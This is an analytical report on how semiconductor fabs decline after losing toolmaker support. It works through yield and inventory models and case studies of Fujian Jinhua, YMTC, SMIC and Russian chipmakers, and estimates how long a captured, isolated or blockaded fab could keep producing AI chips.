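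Wafers already spend most of their time waiting. In one fab's data, *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) found that half of the products spent more than 70 percent of their time waiting. Breakdowns that come in bunches make the waits longer. *A study of variability induced by events dependency in microelectronic production* (2017) took a year of stoppages from each of 19 tools and simulated wafers passing through them at 80 percent utilization, once with the stoppages in their real order and once in a random order. Among the tools where the real order lengthened the time wafers took, the average increase was 174 percent and the median 64 percent. A fab that lacks parts and experienced engineers would probably have more bunching than these tools did.

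Long queues can ruin wafers too. Some steps must start within a set time of the previous one, because the wafer's exposed surface corrodes or picks up contamination while it waits. A fab with growing queues may have to scrap wafers that waited too long or start fewer wafers to keep the queues short.

### The lag from wafers in process

The number of wafers in process equals the monthly output multiplied by the number of months each wafer takes. A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month, each taking six months, has 120,000 in process. If each wafer gets its last EUV layer after four months, as in the remote-shutdown example, 40,000 of the 120,000 no longer need the EUV scanners. That is enough for two months of shipments.

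Shipments therefore lag scanner output by about two months. In the smooth version of the example with cannibalization, scanner capacity drops below the level needed for full output at month 12.6, but shipments don't fall until about month 14.6. The number of layers the bottleneck tools print each week is an earlier sign of the loss than shipments are.

Longer queues reduce shipments while they build up, even if the fab loses no wafers. If waiting raises the time per wafer from six months to seven while the fab keeps starting 20,000 wafers a month, the number in process grows by 20,000, and total shipments over that period fall short by the same amount.

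A fab that expects its scanners to fail could also get about twice as many finished wafers from its last scanner hours by starting no new wafers, as long as its other tools kept working. The 80,000 wafers in process that still need EUV layers are, on average, about halfway through those layers if the layers are evenly spaced. Finishing them therefore takes as much scanner time as printing 40,000 wafers from the start.

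### From wafers to working chips

A finished wafer is worth only as much as the working chips on it. If a wafer has D chip-killing defects per square centimeter on average, a chip with area A has A × D of them on average. If the defects land at random, the chance that a chip has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

This is the Poisson yield formula. The area is in the exponent, so dirty or worn tools lower the yield of large chips far more than that of small ones. *CATCH* (2025) gives the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure as 33 by 26 mm, or 858 mm². *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) lists Nvidia's H100 at 814 mm². The example therefore compares an 8 cm² AI chip with a 1 cm² chip, about the size of a phone processor.

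| | 8 cm² chip | 1 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | 45% | 90% |
| Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | 20% | 82% |
| Working chips per wafer at 0.1 | About 29 of 65 | About 580 of 640 |
| Working chips per wafer at 0.2 | About 13 of 65 | About 525 of 640 |

When defect density doubles, the fab loses 55 percent of its working AI chips but only about 10 percent of its working small chips. Counting wafers instead of working chips misses this loss, because the number of finished wafers is the same in both rows. The error is especially serious after a cut-off, because worn chamber parts, untested substitutes and skipped inspections all raise defect density.

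The Poisson formula is somewhat too harsh on large chips. Real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one chip ruin only that chip. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the formula's predictions for large chips badly pessimistic. A common alternative, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses, is the negative binomial formula:

Y = (1 + A × D / c)^(−c)

Here a smaller c means more clustering. With c = 3, the yield of the 8 cm² chip falls from 49 to 28 percent when defect density doubles. The fab loses 44 percent of its working AI chips instead of 55 percent, which is still several times the loss for small chips. Yield also varies from wafer to wafer, so *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) calculates the probability of getting at least a given number of working chips instead of a single expected number.

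Chipmakers can reduce the loss much further by selling chips that only partly work. An AI chip consists largely of identical processing cores, and the maker can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip, sometimes as a slower product. *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (Sadi and Guin, 2020) found that AI accelerators could tolerate faults in 5 percent of their processing elements while losing less than 1 percent of accuracy. Suppose cores fill 6 of the chip's 8 cm² and the chip can be sold with up to two faulty cores, but any defect in the other 2 cm² ruins it. By the Poisson formula, yield then falls from 80 to 59 percent when defect density doubles, so the fab loses only about a quarter of its salable chips.

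Designers can also divide a large processor into several smaller dies, called chiplets, and join them in one package. If they use four dies of 2 cm², 82 percent of the dies work at the lower defect density and 67 percent at the higher one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* that makers test the dies first and package only the good ones, so a defect wastes one small die instead of the whole processor. However, packaging adds defects of its own, and a fab that has just been cut off would mostly have to make the designs it already had, because it couldn't wait for its customers to redesign their chips.

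The last step is to multiply the share of wafers the fab still finishes by the ratio of its new yield to its old yield. Suppose the fab in the example is down to eight scanners and its defect density has doubled. It finishes half as many wafers as before the cut-off, but makes only 22 percent as many working 8 cm² chips, or 37 percent as many salable ones if it can sell chips with up to two dead cores. If it makes 1 cm² chips instead, it produces 45 percent as many working ones as before.

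## Checking the estimate against fabs that lost service

In the worked example, a fab that gets no new parts keeps full output for several months and then declines. Cases since 2018 give a rough test of that pattern. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory start-up, was about to stop production four months after it lost its American suppliers. The Chinese chipmakers YMTC and SMIC lost American service in 2022 and have grown since. The Russian chipmakers Mikron and Angstrem also lost most Western support that year but kept making much older kinds of chips. None of these companies had EUV scanners, and YMTC and SMIC kept the support of ASML and Tokyo Electron.

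### Fujian Jinhua

In late 2018, Fujian Jinhua was close to opening a $6 billion fab in Jinjiang, China, to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. According to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions*, it had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line that made 5,000 usable wafers a month. Full-scale production of 60,000 a month was due to begin within months. The Taiwanese contract chipmaker UMC was developing the manufacturing process with Jinhua, and engineers from ASML and KLA were on the fab floor advising its staff.

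The US government accused Jinhua of stealing technology from Micron, an American memory maker. On October 30, it added Jinhua to the Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive American items. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) applied the license requirement to all goods, software and technology under US export rules, with a presumption that officials would refuse applications. The order therefore covered American chemicals and spare parts as well as tools.

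Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua on the day of the announcement. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too, and ASML's left within days, abandoning work on a second production line. UMC suspended its joint research with Jinhua on October 31. The Chinese toolmaker Naura was still shipping equipment in November, and trucks were still bringing chemicals for testing.

Jinhua meant to keep the pilot line running, but by early 2019 it had almost run out of imported materials and expected to halt production by March, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. UMC had dissolved the team developing the DRAM process, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua were back in Taiwan.

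Four months is somewhat longer than the four to 12 weeks that most process materials would last at normal output, but a pilot line running at a twelfth of the planned volume would use its stock slowly. Neither account mentions a tool breaking down, so the case provides almost no evidence about how fast tools fail. Jinhua had also lost the partner that was developing its process and would probably have stalled even if every tool had kept working.

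Measured against its plan, Jinhua lost 60,000 wafers a month, but the fab had only ever made 5,000, so most of the loss was capacity that did not exist yet. A new line still needs toolmakers to install its machines and tune each step, help that a running line has already had.

Jinhua survived, although McGuire says it nearly went out of business. Micron settled its dispute with the company in December 2023, and a US judge acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges two months later. The acquittal did not by itself lift the export restrictions. In 2024, press reports named Jinhua as part of a Huawei-led group trying to make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. There are no reliable public figures for how many wafers it makes now.

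### YMTC's stocks and substitute parts

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones, computers and data centers, in Wuhan. NAND memory cells are stacked in layers, and adding layers depends more on deposition and deep etching than on fine lithography. YMTC was already an established producer when it lost American service. It had begun mass-producing 128-layer chips in 2021 and 232-layer chips in 2022, according to Caixin Global (2026).

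YMTC depended heavily on American tools for etching. According to Fuller's *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023), YMTC made 46 percent of its 2021 etching purchases from Lam Research, 11.3 percent from Applied Materials and 17.9 percent from Tokyo Electron. Three Chinese-owned companies supplied another 20.7 percent. If the installed tools had a similar mix, more than half of YMTC's etching capacity relied on the two American companies that were about to leave.

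Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reports that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing staff from YMTC, or preparing to, within a week of the October 2022 rules. One person familiar with the matter expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled components. The company had had years to build up that stock. In 2018, after the US acted against Jinhua, some observers already expected it to target YMTC eventually. How much YMTC bought in those years is not public.

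By the second half of 2023, YMTC was urgently looking for Chinese copies of Lam's parts, including electrostatic chucks. One of Che's sources called the effort a matter of life or death. That June, YMTC's chairman, Chen Nanxiang, had suggested that suppliers who couldn't keep their tools running should buy them back.

The timing fits the earlier estimate, in which a fab with one to three months' stock of chucks has almost none left after about a year. But the support is weak, because YMTC may have started with a much larger stock and begun its search well before it ran short. Che also relied on two anonymous sources, and there is no public count of chambers that stopped for lack of a chuck.

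### What happened to YMTC's output

The market research firm Yole expected American restrictions to hold YMTC back. Clarke reports in *China is not backing down on memory, says Yole* that the firm thought production was effectively capped at 115,000 to 120,000 wafers a month. Yole also warned that capacity could shrink for lack of spares and consumables.

In August 2026, Caixin Global put the capacity of YMTC's first two phases at about 160,000 wafers a month, all of it in use. That is 33 to 39 percent above Yole's cap. The comparison is rough because YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together, and the two figures may not count wafers the same way.

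Other measures point to growth too. Kwon (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, reports that the research firm Counterpoint estimated YMTC's share of world NAND shipments at 16.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix. Caixin Global gives Counterpoint's figure as 14 percent, but it may have confused shipments with revenue, since Counterpoint estimated YMTC's share of first-quarter revenue at 14 percent.

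Revenue is a poor guide to production volume. Baptista reports for Reuters that YMTC's parent company took in 47 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. But the average selling price was 173 percent above its 2025 level. If prices in early 2025 were close to that year's average, the volume sold rose by about 80 percent. Part of that increase would come from fitting more data on each wafer.

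YMTC's technology also advanced, but its newest chips made with Chinese equipment had more defects and lower yields. By 2024, Chinese tools had taken over major production steps, but YMTC still needed tools from ASML and Lam Research, according to TechNode, which cites Bloomberg and the analysis firm TechInsights. Caixin Global reports that YMTC is now moving toward products with more than 300 layers. SK Hynix began mass-producing a 321-layer chip in November 2024, so the restrictions may have slowed YMTC's progress more than they reduced its output.

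YMTC's plans suggest it expects to need fewer foreign tools, but still some. A third phase, due to start by the end of 2026, is designed to add 100,000 wafers a month. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company wants to buy up to 70 percent of the equipment for a fourth fab from Chinese suppliers, a much higher share than in its existing operations. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's most advanced memory still depends on foreign tools.

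The American cut-off of YMTC may also have been less complete than the rules suggested. Fuller found that Applied Materials' and Lam Research's sales to China fell for almost three quarters after October 2022, then surged in the third quarter of 2023. A source close to American toolmakers told Fuller that the Commerce Department was approving licenses widely. This means that many more American machines and parts were entering China than a strict policy would have allowed. Some could have reached fabs that weren't supposed to have them, though this doesn't show that YMTC received any.

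### SMIC's 7 nm lines

SMIC lost American support more gradually. The US government put it on the Entity List in 2020, almost two years before American engineers had to stop servicing tools at advanced Chinese fabs. Its most advanced fab, SMIC South, has China's largest 7 nm production line. McGuire describes the fab as completely cut off from American technology, but says companies from US-allied countries still keep staff on site. Their tools and maintenance have helped SMIC's advanced fabs expand and improve their yields.

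Fuller describes a looser cut-off than McGuire does and attributes SMIC's production of a 7 nm chip for Huawei's 2023 phone directly to lax American licensing. Their accounts partly cover different periods, since Fuller wrote in 2023 and McGuire in 2025. The line may well have received American equipment in the first year of the restrictions even though American engineers no longer serviced it.

SMIC's process has also improved. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone processor made on N+3, a newer version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process. N+3 packs circuits more densely than earlier versions but remains well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. A fab that could barely keep its tools running would have struggled to introduce a denser process, so the chip is good evidence that at least part of the line works well. The teardown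 can't show how many chips SMIC had to discard.

The number of AI chips is harder to establish. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025, a figure that Fedasiuk and Torres cite in their report for the American Enterprise Institute. They say most of these used dies from wafers that TSMC made and Huawei imported before sanctions took effect. If "most" means more than half, SMIC supplied the silicon for fewer than 400,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Counting all 800,000 as SMIC's output would therefore overstate it by at least a factor of two, and perhaps four.

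The best-known figure for 2026 is Huawei's production target of 1.6 million logic dies. Some of Huawei's processors use two of these dies, so the number of finished AI chips would be smaller.

Yield estimates vary with the process and the date. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, twice the share of a year earlier. The 20 percent figure that Fedasiuk and Torres cite is for SMIC's 5 nm process, which is harder to run. SMIC doesn't publish yields for either process.

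SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm capacity either. Rough outside estimates for 2025 ranged from about 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. As a check, *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43 percent and that of Cambricon, another AI chip designer, at 11 percent. The earlier estimate for Huawei's target was 100,000 wafers a year at a 20 percent yield, or about 8,300 a month. If those wafers made up Huawei's whole share, SMIC's advanced capacity would be about 19,000 wafers a month. Huawei also needs wafers for phone processors, which would raise the total, while a 40 percent yield would halve the number needed for AI dies. The result is consistent with the lower outside estimates, but the basis for the column's figures is unclear and the calculation assumes that Huawei meets its target.

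Customers want more 7nm chips than SMIC can make. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call this shortage a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. The shortage could result from failing tools, poor yields or fast-growing demand, so we can't tell from it whether the line is decaying.

SMIC's published results don't settle the question because they cover the whole company, including its many older fabs. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But its co-chief executive credited the results to unexpectedly strong demand for power-management chips,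 specialty memory and controllers. SMIC can make many of these on older processes, so both figures could rise while 7 nm output stayed flat.

McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep running its deep ultraviolet scanners without ASML's service. SMIC's record doesn't test that judgment, because ASML never left. It does show that a fab can run and improve a 7 nm process for years after American engineers leave, if it keeps other foreign support and can buy more tools.

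### Mikron and Angstrem

Mikron and Angstrem are both in Zelenograd, a center of Russia's electronics industry on the edge of Moscow. Mikron is the country's largest chipmaker and mainly uses 180 and 90 nm processes, while Angstrem's are mostly older. The United States restricted technology exports to all of Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and imposed financial sanctions on Mikron on March 31. Europe and Japan imposed similar controls. The cut-off was therefore much broader than YMTC's or SMIC's, although China did not join it.

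The effects on output are poorly documented. Mikron reportedly made about 3,000 wafers a month in 2022 and planned to double that with a state-backed loan. Both companies were still making chips in 2024, but neither has published wafer counts and yields for the period in between. Output may have fallen and recovered, or held steady while more chips failed. Ukrainian drones have also struck Russian electronics plants, so a drop in production would not necessarily be a result of lost service.

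Parts for older ASML machines still reached Russian companies through intermediaries in China, according to Dutch press reports in late 2024. In July 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia.

This trade is far easier for old machines than for new ones. Toolmakers sold thousands of tools for 200 mm wafers, the size Mikron uses, and many have since changed hands. Dealers also break up retired machines and sell the parts. A buyer in Zelenograd has to find only one seller who doesn't ask where a part is going. By contrast, ASML's internal presentation listed 26 retired EUV scanners.

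Russia's chips can also be made with dirtier tools. Mikron's chips for transit cards, bank cards and passports are a small fraction of the size of an AI chip. At one defect per square centimeter, the Poisson formula gives a yield of 90 percent for a 0.1 cm² chip and 0.03 percent for an 8 cm² AI chip. A fab could therefore supply a country's bank card chips using tools that would be useless for AI chips.

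### Comparing the cases

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC | SMIC's 7 nm lines | Mikron and Angstrem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the line | Pilot line, still starting up | Running and expanding | Running and expanding | Running for many years |
| Support lost | American toolmakers, ASML and UMC | American toolmakers | American toolmakers | Most Western and Japanese suppliers |
| Support left | Chinese toolmakers, some materials | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Chinese toolmakers | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Chinese toolmakers | Intermediaries, mainly in China |
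| Warning | Almost none | Several years, informally | Almost two years on the Entity List | Narrower sanctions from 2014 |
| Chips | DRAM | 128- and 232-layer NAND | 7 nm logic | Mostly 90 nm and older |
| Later output | About to stop after four months | A third or more above the predicted cap by 2026 | More advanced chips, volume uncertain | Still producing in 2024, volume uncertain |

The sharpest contrast is between Jinhua and YMTC, two Chinese memory makers founded in the same year. The maturity of their lines may help explain their different outcomes, but Jinhua also lost both ASML and its process partner, along with much of its supply of materials, and it had far less time to prepare. Any of these could have stopped it, and four cases are too few to work out how much each factor contributed.

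The details still suggest that supplies and experienced staff are part of the explanation. Jinhua ran short of materials and experienced engineers within months, before most of its expensive components would have worn out. YMTC had a working process, staff who knew it, and a continuing supply of chemicals, so it had time to find new parts. How advanced a fab's chips are explains little by itself, because SMIC was making some of the most advanced chips in China and easily outlasted Jinhua.

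What a fab can still obtain seems to predict its future better than the number of companies that have left. Mikron and Angstrem lost more toolmakers than YMTC did and kept operating, but they could buy used parts on a worldwide market.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate fabs that were already running. In 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected Jinhua and Hefei Changxin, now CXMT, to be forced out of the market. The market watchers were nearly right about Jinhua, but CXMT went on to raise 66.6 billion yuan in a stock offering in July 2026, according to Caixin Global. Yole also set its cap for YMTC too low. These are only two failed forecasts, and both concerned companies that kept some foreign toolmakers as suppliers and had a government willing to pay for new ones.

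### What the record means for the calculation

YMTC's record can show which assumptions in the worked example need changing, but it can't confirm or refute the example's numbers, which are fictional. With perfect cannibalization and no new parts, the example fab would produce about 29 percent of its full output after 42 months. YMTC was running at nearly full capacity in the first quarter of 2026, about 42 months after its American suppliers left. Long-lived parts and large stocks may explain some of the difference, but new parts and new tools probably explain more.

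A small change to the formula can represent new parts. If other suppliers meet a share f of the fab's need for each type, its stock has to cover only the rest:

T = S / (N × r × (1 − f))

In the example, the spares last 7.2 months if other suppliers meet none of the need (f = 0), 14.4 months if they meet half, and 72 months if they meet 90 percent. A supplier that can't fully replace Lam Research could still keep a fab running for years if the fab started with a reasonable stock of spares.

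This works only if the new suppliers cover every critical part. Suppose they can supply nine of the ten types without limit but can't make the tenth. Spares of that type still run out after 7.2 months, and full output still ends at month 12.6, as in the original example with perfect cannibalization. Moving parts between failed scanners no longer helps, because all of them are missing the same part.

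YMTC and SMIC never lost their supply of scanner parts, which are the hardest to replace, and this may be why the Chinese cases look so encouraging. Fouquet's remark that fabs run normally after their toolmakers leave broadly fits YMTC's volume, but not its reported defects.

The Russian companies lost ASML's support, but their machines have a large secondhand market. Their apparent resilience is not a sound basis for an estimate for an EUV fab, because the few retired EUV scanners could not supply enough good droplet generators.

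Past cases suggest that a fab that runs on immersion scanners and loses only American service can keep running for a long time, though its yield will likely fall before its output does. If toolmakers withdraw, an operator could reasonably use a high value of f for simple etching parts, a lower one for chucks and generators, and one near zero for EUV source modules until someone demonstrates a substitute. No case provides a measured value of f for any of these parts.

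### Decay that growth can hide

A company's total output can rise while its old tools fail, as long as it adds new ones faster. Caijing's *长存控股闯关IPO*, an analysis of the parent company's prospectus by a Chinese business magazine, reports that YMTC spent about 96 billion yuan on long-term assets from 2023 through March 2026. That was almost twice its depreciation and amortization of about 51 billion yuan, the accounting estimate of how much value its existing assets lost.

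If YMTC had 120,000 wafers a month of capacity when American service stopped, its 160,000 in 2026 could be the original 120,000 plus 40,000 from new tools, or 90,000 from the old tools plus 70,000 from new ones. The total is the same either way, but in the second case the original lines would have lost a quarter of their capacity, or about 8 percent a year. A fab that couldn't buy new tools would have no added capacity to offset that loss.

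Utilization figures can't distinguish these possibilities either. According to Caijing, YMTC used 98.02 percent of its NAND capacity in the first quarter of 2026. Utilization is output divided by capacity, and a company may leave tools that no longer work out of its capacity. A fab that once made 100,000 wafers a month could therefore lose a fifth of its capacity, run the rest at full capacity and still report close to 100 percent.

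Market conditions can also distort the record. Memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, and YMTC's parent lost 19.18 billion yuan in 2023. Memory makers often slow their lines in a slump. If YMTC did so, it would have used fewer edge rings and chucks in the first year after the cut-off, when it most needed time to find replacements. The AI boom then pushed memory prices so high that even a line with poor yields could make money. An AI chip fab that lost service during a boom would not get the extra time that a slowdown provides.

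Companies also have good reasons to conceal their condition. Admitting that tools were failing would worry customers and show foreign governments which restrictions worked best, and boasting of substitutes might draw restrictions on those too. Before the 2026 prospectus, YMTC had not disclosed detailed operating data, according to Bamboo Works' *YMTC prepares for IPO*. An investor's filing had indicated that the parent made a profit of 531 million yuan in 2023, whereas the prospectus showed a loss of 19.18 billion. Anyone who judged YMTC's health from the earlier number would have been badly misled, although the two figures may have used different accounting or covered different parts of the group.

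Even the prospectus contains only hints about maintenance. It lists buying key machines and spare parts among the risks from trade policy, but ranks geopolitics below the need for constant investment and swings in memory prices. According to TrendForce, the company plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan of the proceeds on upgrading its production lines, partly to improve yield. The upgrades could be a sign that substitute parts have lowered yield, or they could be the ordinary modernization that every memory maker carries out.

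A much better test would follow one group of tools from the day service stopped and exclude anything bought later. It would track how many of the original etchers still run, how many wafers each processes and how many good chips they yield. The fabs almost certainly have these records. Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as large orders for domestic etchers at a site that isn't expanding, or repeated purchases of a single kind of part.

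## How long a captured or isolated fab could make AI chips

YMTC and SMIC kept operating after American suppliers withdrew because they could still buy tools, parts and materials from other countries. A fab seized by an army or cut off by a naval blockade would have access to much less. The estimates here cover a Taiwanese EUV fab under Chinese occupation, a Chinese immersion line that loses ASML and Tokyo Electron as well as its American suppliers, and a Taiwanese EUV fab under blockade.

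Output means the number of working AI chips, each about 8 cm², that the fab makes per month. Chips are counted when their wafers get the last critical layer, about two months before they would ship. Making large AI chips counts as impractical once output falls below a tenth of its starting level. That threshold is a judgment. A company would stop much sooner, and a government that badly wanted the chips might continue a little longer.

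| Situation | Output begins to fall | Output halves | Large AI chips no longer practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured EUV fab, scanners disabled | At once | At once | At once |
| Captured EUV fab, scanners working | At once to 3 months | At once to 3 months | 1–9 months |
| Chinese immersion line, 7 nm | 2–12 months | 6–36 months | 10 months to more than 4 years |
| Chinese immersion line, 5 nm | 1–6 months | 3–18 months | 8–36 months |
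| Blockaded EUV fab | 1–6 weeks | 3–12 weeks | 1–5 months |

The ranges cover only the logic dies. A finished AI accelerator also needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which CNAS describes as a chokepoint that South Korea controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Huawei is trying to build a Chinese supply of both.

### A Taiwanese EUV fab seized by force

Suppose the occupier takes the fab undamaged and restores its power and water. The foreign engineers have left, along with half of the experienced local ones. No toolmaker will support the fab and no Japanese company will sell it materials, but China can supply gases, bulk chemicals and simple parts. The fab has 20 EUV scanners, needs 16 of them, and normally finishes 20,000 wafers a month. Day zero is the day the occupier is ready to restart production, which could be weeks or months after the fighting.

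These assumptions favor the occupier. In a Bristol AI Safety Centre report on Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason point out that China could use TSMC's fabs only if skilled TSMC and ASML engineers were available and willing to work. They consider sabotage a more credible option for Taiwan than demolition, and give photomasks as an example of a vulnerable target. A fab can't print anything without good masks, even if every scanner works. An occupier would have a hard time replacing EUV masks because, according to Gilli and colleagues, only two or three companies, including Hoya and AGC, make the blanks. It would mostly have to make whatever designs it found masks for.

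If someone has permanently disabled the scanners, the fab can't print any more EUV layers, but about 40,000 of the 120,000 wafers in process already have all of theirs. At the earlier example's yields of 13 to 29 working chips per wafer, those wafers would provide 0.5–1.2 million large AI chips if all of them carried only such chips. The real number would be much lower, because leading-edge fabs also make phone and computer processors, and many wafers would spoil while the fab stood idle.

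Even a fraction of that would be valuable to China. Huawei's target for all of 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that China's best AI chips had about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American ones. Disabling the scanners would still leave the occupier with a large one-time supply of chips, unless someone also removed or destroyed the wafers.

If the scanners still work, photoresist would probably run out first. A few companies based in Japan, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical, make most of the EUV photoresist that fabs have approved for volume production. If the fab had enough in stock for 4–12 weeks at full speed, it could print all the EUV layers on about 18,000 to 55,000 new wafers. If it had only enough engineers to run at half speed, the same stock would last 8–24 weeks.

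As in the earlier example, the occupier would get more chips by starting no new wafers. If it first finished the wafers furthest along in production, the smallest stock of photoresist would cover about 54,000 of the 80,000 that still need EUV layers. This assumes that the wafers survived the fighting and that one stock of photoresist serves every layer. Neither assumption is likely to be entirely true.

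If the occupier could smuggle in photoresist, droplet generators would be the next limit. In the earlier example with ten spares, every generator was overdue for replacement after four and a half months. At half speed that would take about nine months, the late end of the range in the table. A fab could run beyond that on failing generators, but its collectors would be dim and dirty by then, with nobody to refurbish them.

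The effect of losing the engineers would be harder to predict. Yadav and Reason write that ASML's machines might not work effectively for even a day without someone managing them. That may be true of an empty building, but TSMC's own staff already do some of the routine maintenance. An occupier who could persuade or force enough of them to stay could probably restart some production. With ASML's support engineers gone, though, nobody would be left to fix the harder faults. Those engineers work 12-hour shifts day and night, according to Gilli and colleagues, and the scanners need continuous adjustment.

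The fab could be more useful to China as a source of parts than as a working factory. Its immersion scanners, etchers and stockrooms contain thousands of components that fit tools on the mainland. Removing them would end production in Taiwan but could extend the life of Chinese immersion lines.

### A Chinese immersion line without ASML and Tokyo Electron

The example line makes 20,000 wafers a month, close to the lower end of outside estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity. At 110 exposures per wafer, and with each scanner running at half its theoretical limit, it needs 22 immersion scanners. Suppose it has 25 when all foreign toolmakers stop their support. Assume also that chemicals and gases keep arriving, and that the local engineers who used to work for ASML and Tokyo Electron now work for the fab.

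The shortage of laser chambers is the easiest to calculate. If each chamber lasts eight and a half months, the 25 scanners use about three a month. With nine spares in stock and no way to get more, the line runs out of spares after three months and then loses about three scanners a month. It has fewer than 22 working scanners after month 4 and fewer than 11 just before month 8. The last chamber reaches the end of its rated life after eleven and a half months.

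Yield would probably fall before the fab ran out of working chambers, because calibrating scanners without ASML's software and fitting copied parts to etchers both add defects. Under the Poisson formula, doubling the defect density squares the yield, which would cut reported yields from 40 percent to 16 percent at 7 nm and from 20 percent to 4 percent at 5 nm.

| Increase in defect density | Share of working 7 nm chips left | Share of working 5 nm chips left |
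|---|---|---|
| By half | 63% | 45% |
| Doubled | 40% | 20% |
| Tripled | 16% | 4% |

A 5 nm line could therefore lose more than half its output even with every scanner still running. The formula exaggerates the loss for large chips, especially if Huawei can sell chips with a few dead cores, but the 5 nm line would still lose a larger share of its output. Even before a cutoff, approaching 5 nm with immersion scanners means larger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times, according to *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A longer process also gives worn tools more chances to ruin a wafer. If a 5 nm wafer needed 150 exposures instead of 110, the same 22 scanners could print fewer than 15,000 wafers a month.

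The early end of the 7 nm range assumes both that defect density rises by half and that the line gets no new laser chambers after its first nine. In that case, output halves between months 5 and 6 and falls below a tenth of its starting level soon after month 10.

The late end depends on how the Chinese government shares out parts. All 343 immersion scanners would use about 40 laser chambers a month, but the AI line needs only three. If Chinese suppliers could make that many, and the line got all of them, its lasers could run indefinitely. The government could also take chambers from other fabs. On average these would be half worn, so 100 of them would have about 425 months of combined use left, enough to run 25 scanners for another 17 months. The scanners that lost their chambers would stop production, which might include the memory that AI chips need. Chambers also can't be swapped between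 Cymer and Gigaphoton lasers.

With that kind of priority and a year's stock of parts, the 7 nm line might keep full output for about a year and stay above half for three. A lack of stages, sensors and optics, which are hard to copy but which most scanners rarely need, would probably be what finally stopped it. But with more than 300 other scanners to take these parts from, the line might never fall below a tenth of its starting output.

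A shortage of skilled engineers is one reason to doubt the late end of the range. CNAS argues that China has a limited number of top lithography engineers and would have to choose between having them maintain old scanners and having them develop new ones. New scanners are also unlikely to arrive in time to keep the line running. The AI Futures Project uses the mid-2030s as its starting point for when China will produce immersion scanners on a commercial scale, and the late 2030s for EUV scanners.

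### A blockaded fab with its engineers still there

The blockaded fab is the same size as the captured one and keeps all its own staff, plus the toolmakers' engineers who live nearby. Its data connection works, so they can still ask colleagues abroad for help. But no ships or aircraft get through, and the whole island is short of fuel.

Taiwan imports 97 percent of its energy, according to Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan. More than 40 percent of its power plants burn liquefied natural gas (LNG), and the island keeps about 11 days' supply in reserve, Tom's Hardware reports. The government plans to raise the legal minimum reserve from 11 days to 14 in 2027 (Daily Herald).

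In war games by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Taiwan's natural gas ran out after about 10 days of blockade, its coal after seven weeks and its oil after 20 weeks, according to The Strategist, which is published by an Australian defense think tank. These figures are close to Taiwan's ordinary stocks, which China Russia Report's *Taiwan's LNG security amid the Iran war* puts at 8–12 days of consumption for LNG and about 49 days for coal. The war-game results therefore reflect how much fuel Taiwan stores more than how a government would ration it.

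Fabs would probably keep their electricity longer than most users. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's power, so power plants that don't burn gas could supply it if households and other factories went without electricity. The deputy head of Taiwan's Energy Administration, Chen Chung-hsien, promised chip plants stable power during the 2026 gas shortage. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, expects such protection to work at first but not to last, because leading-edge fabs are very sensitive to power problems. Coal stocks would also run down faster once coal had to replace gas, and by the seventh week the government might have to choose between supplying fabs and supplying hospitals.

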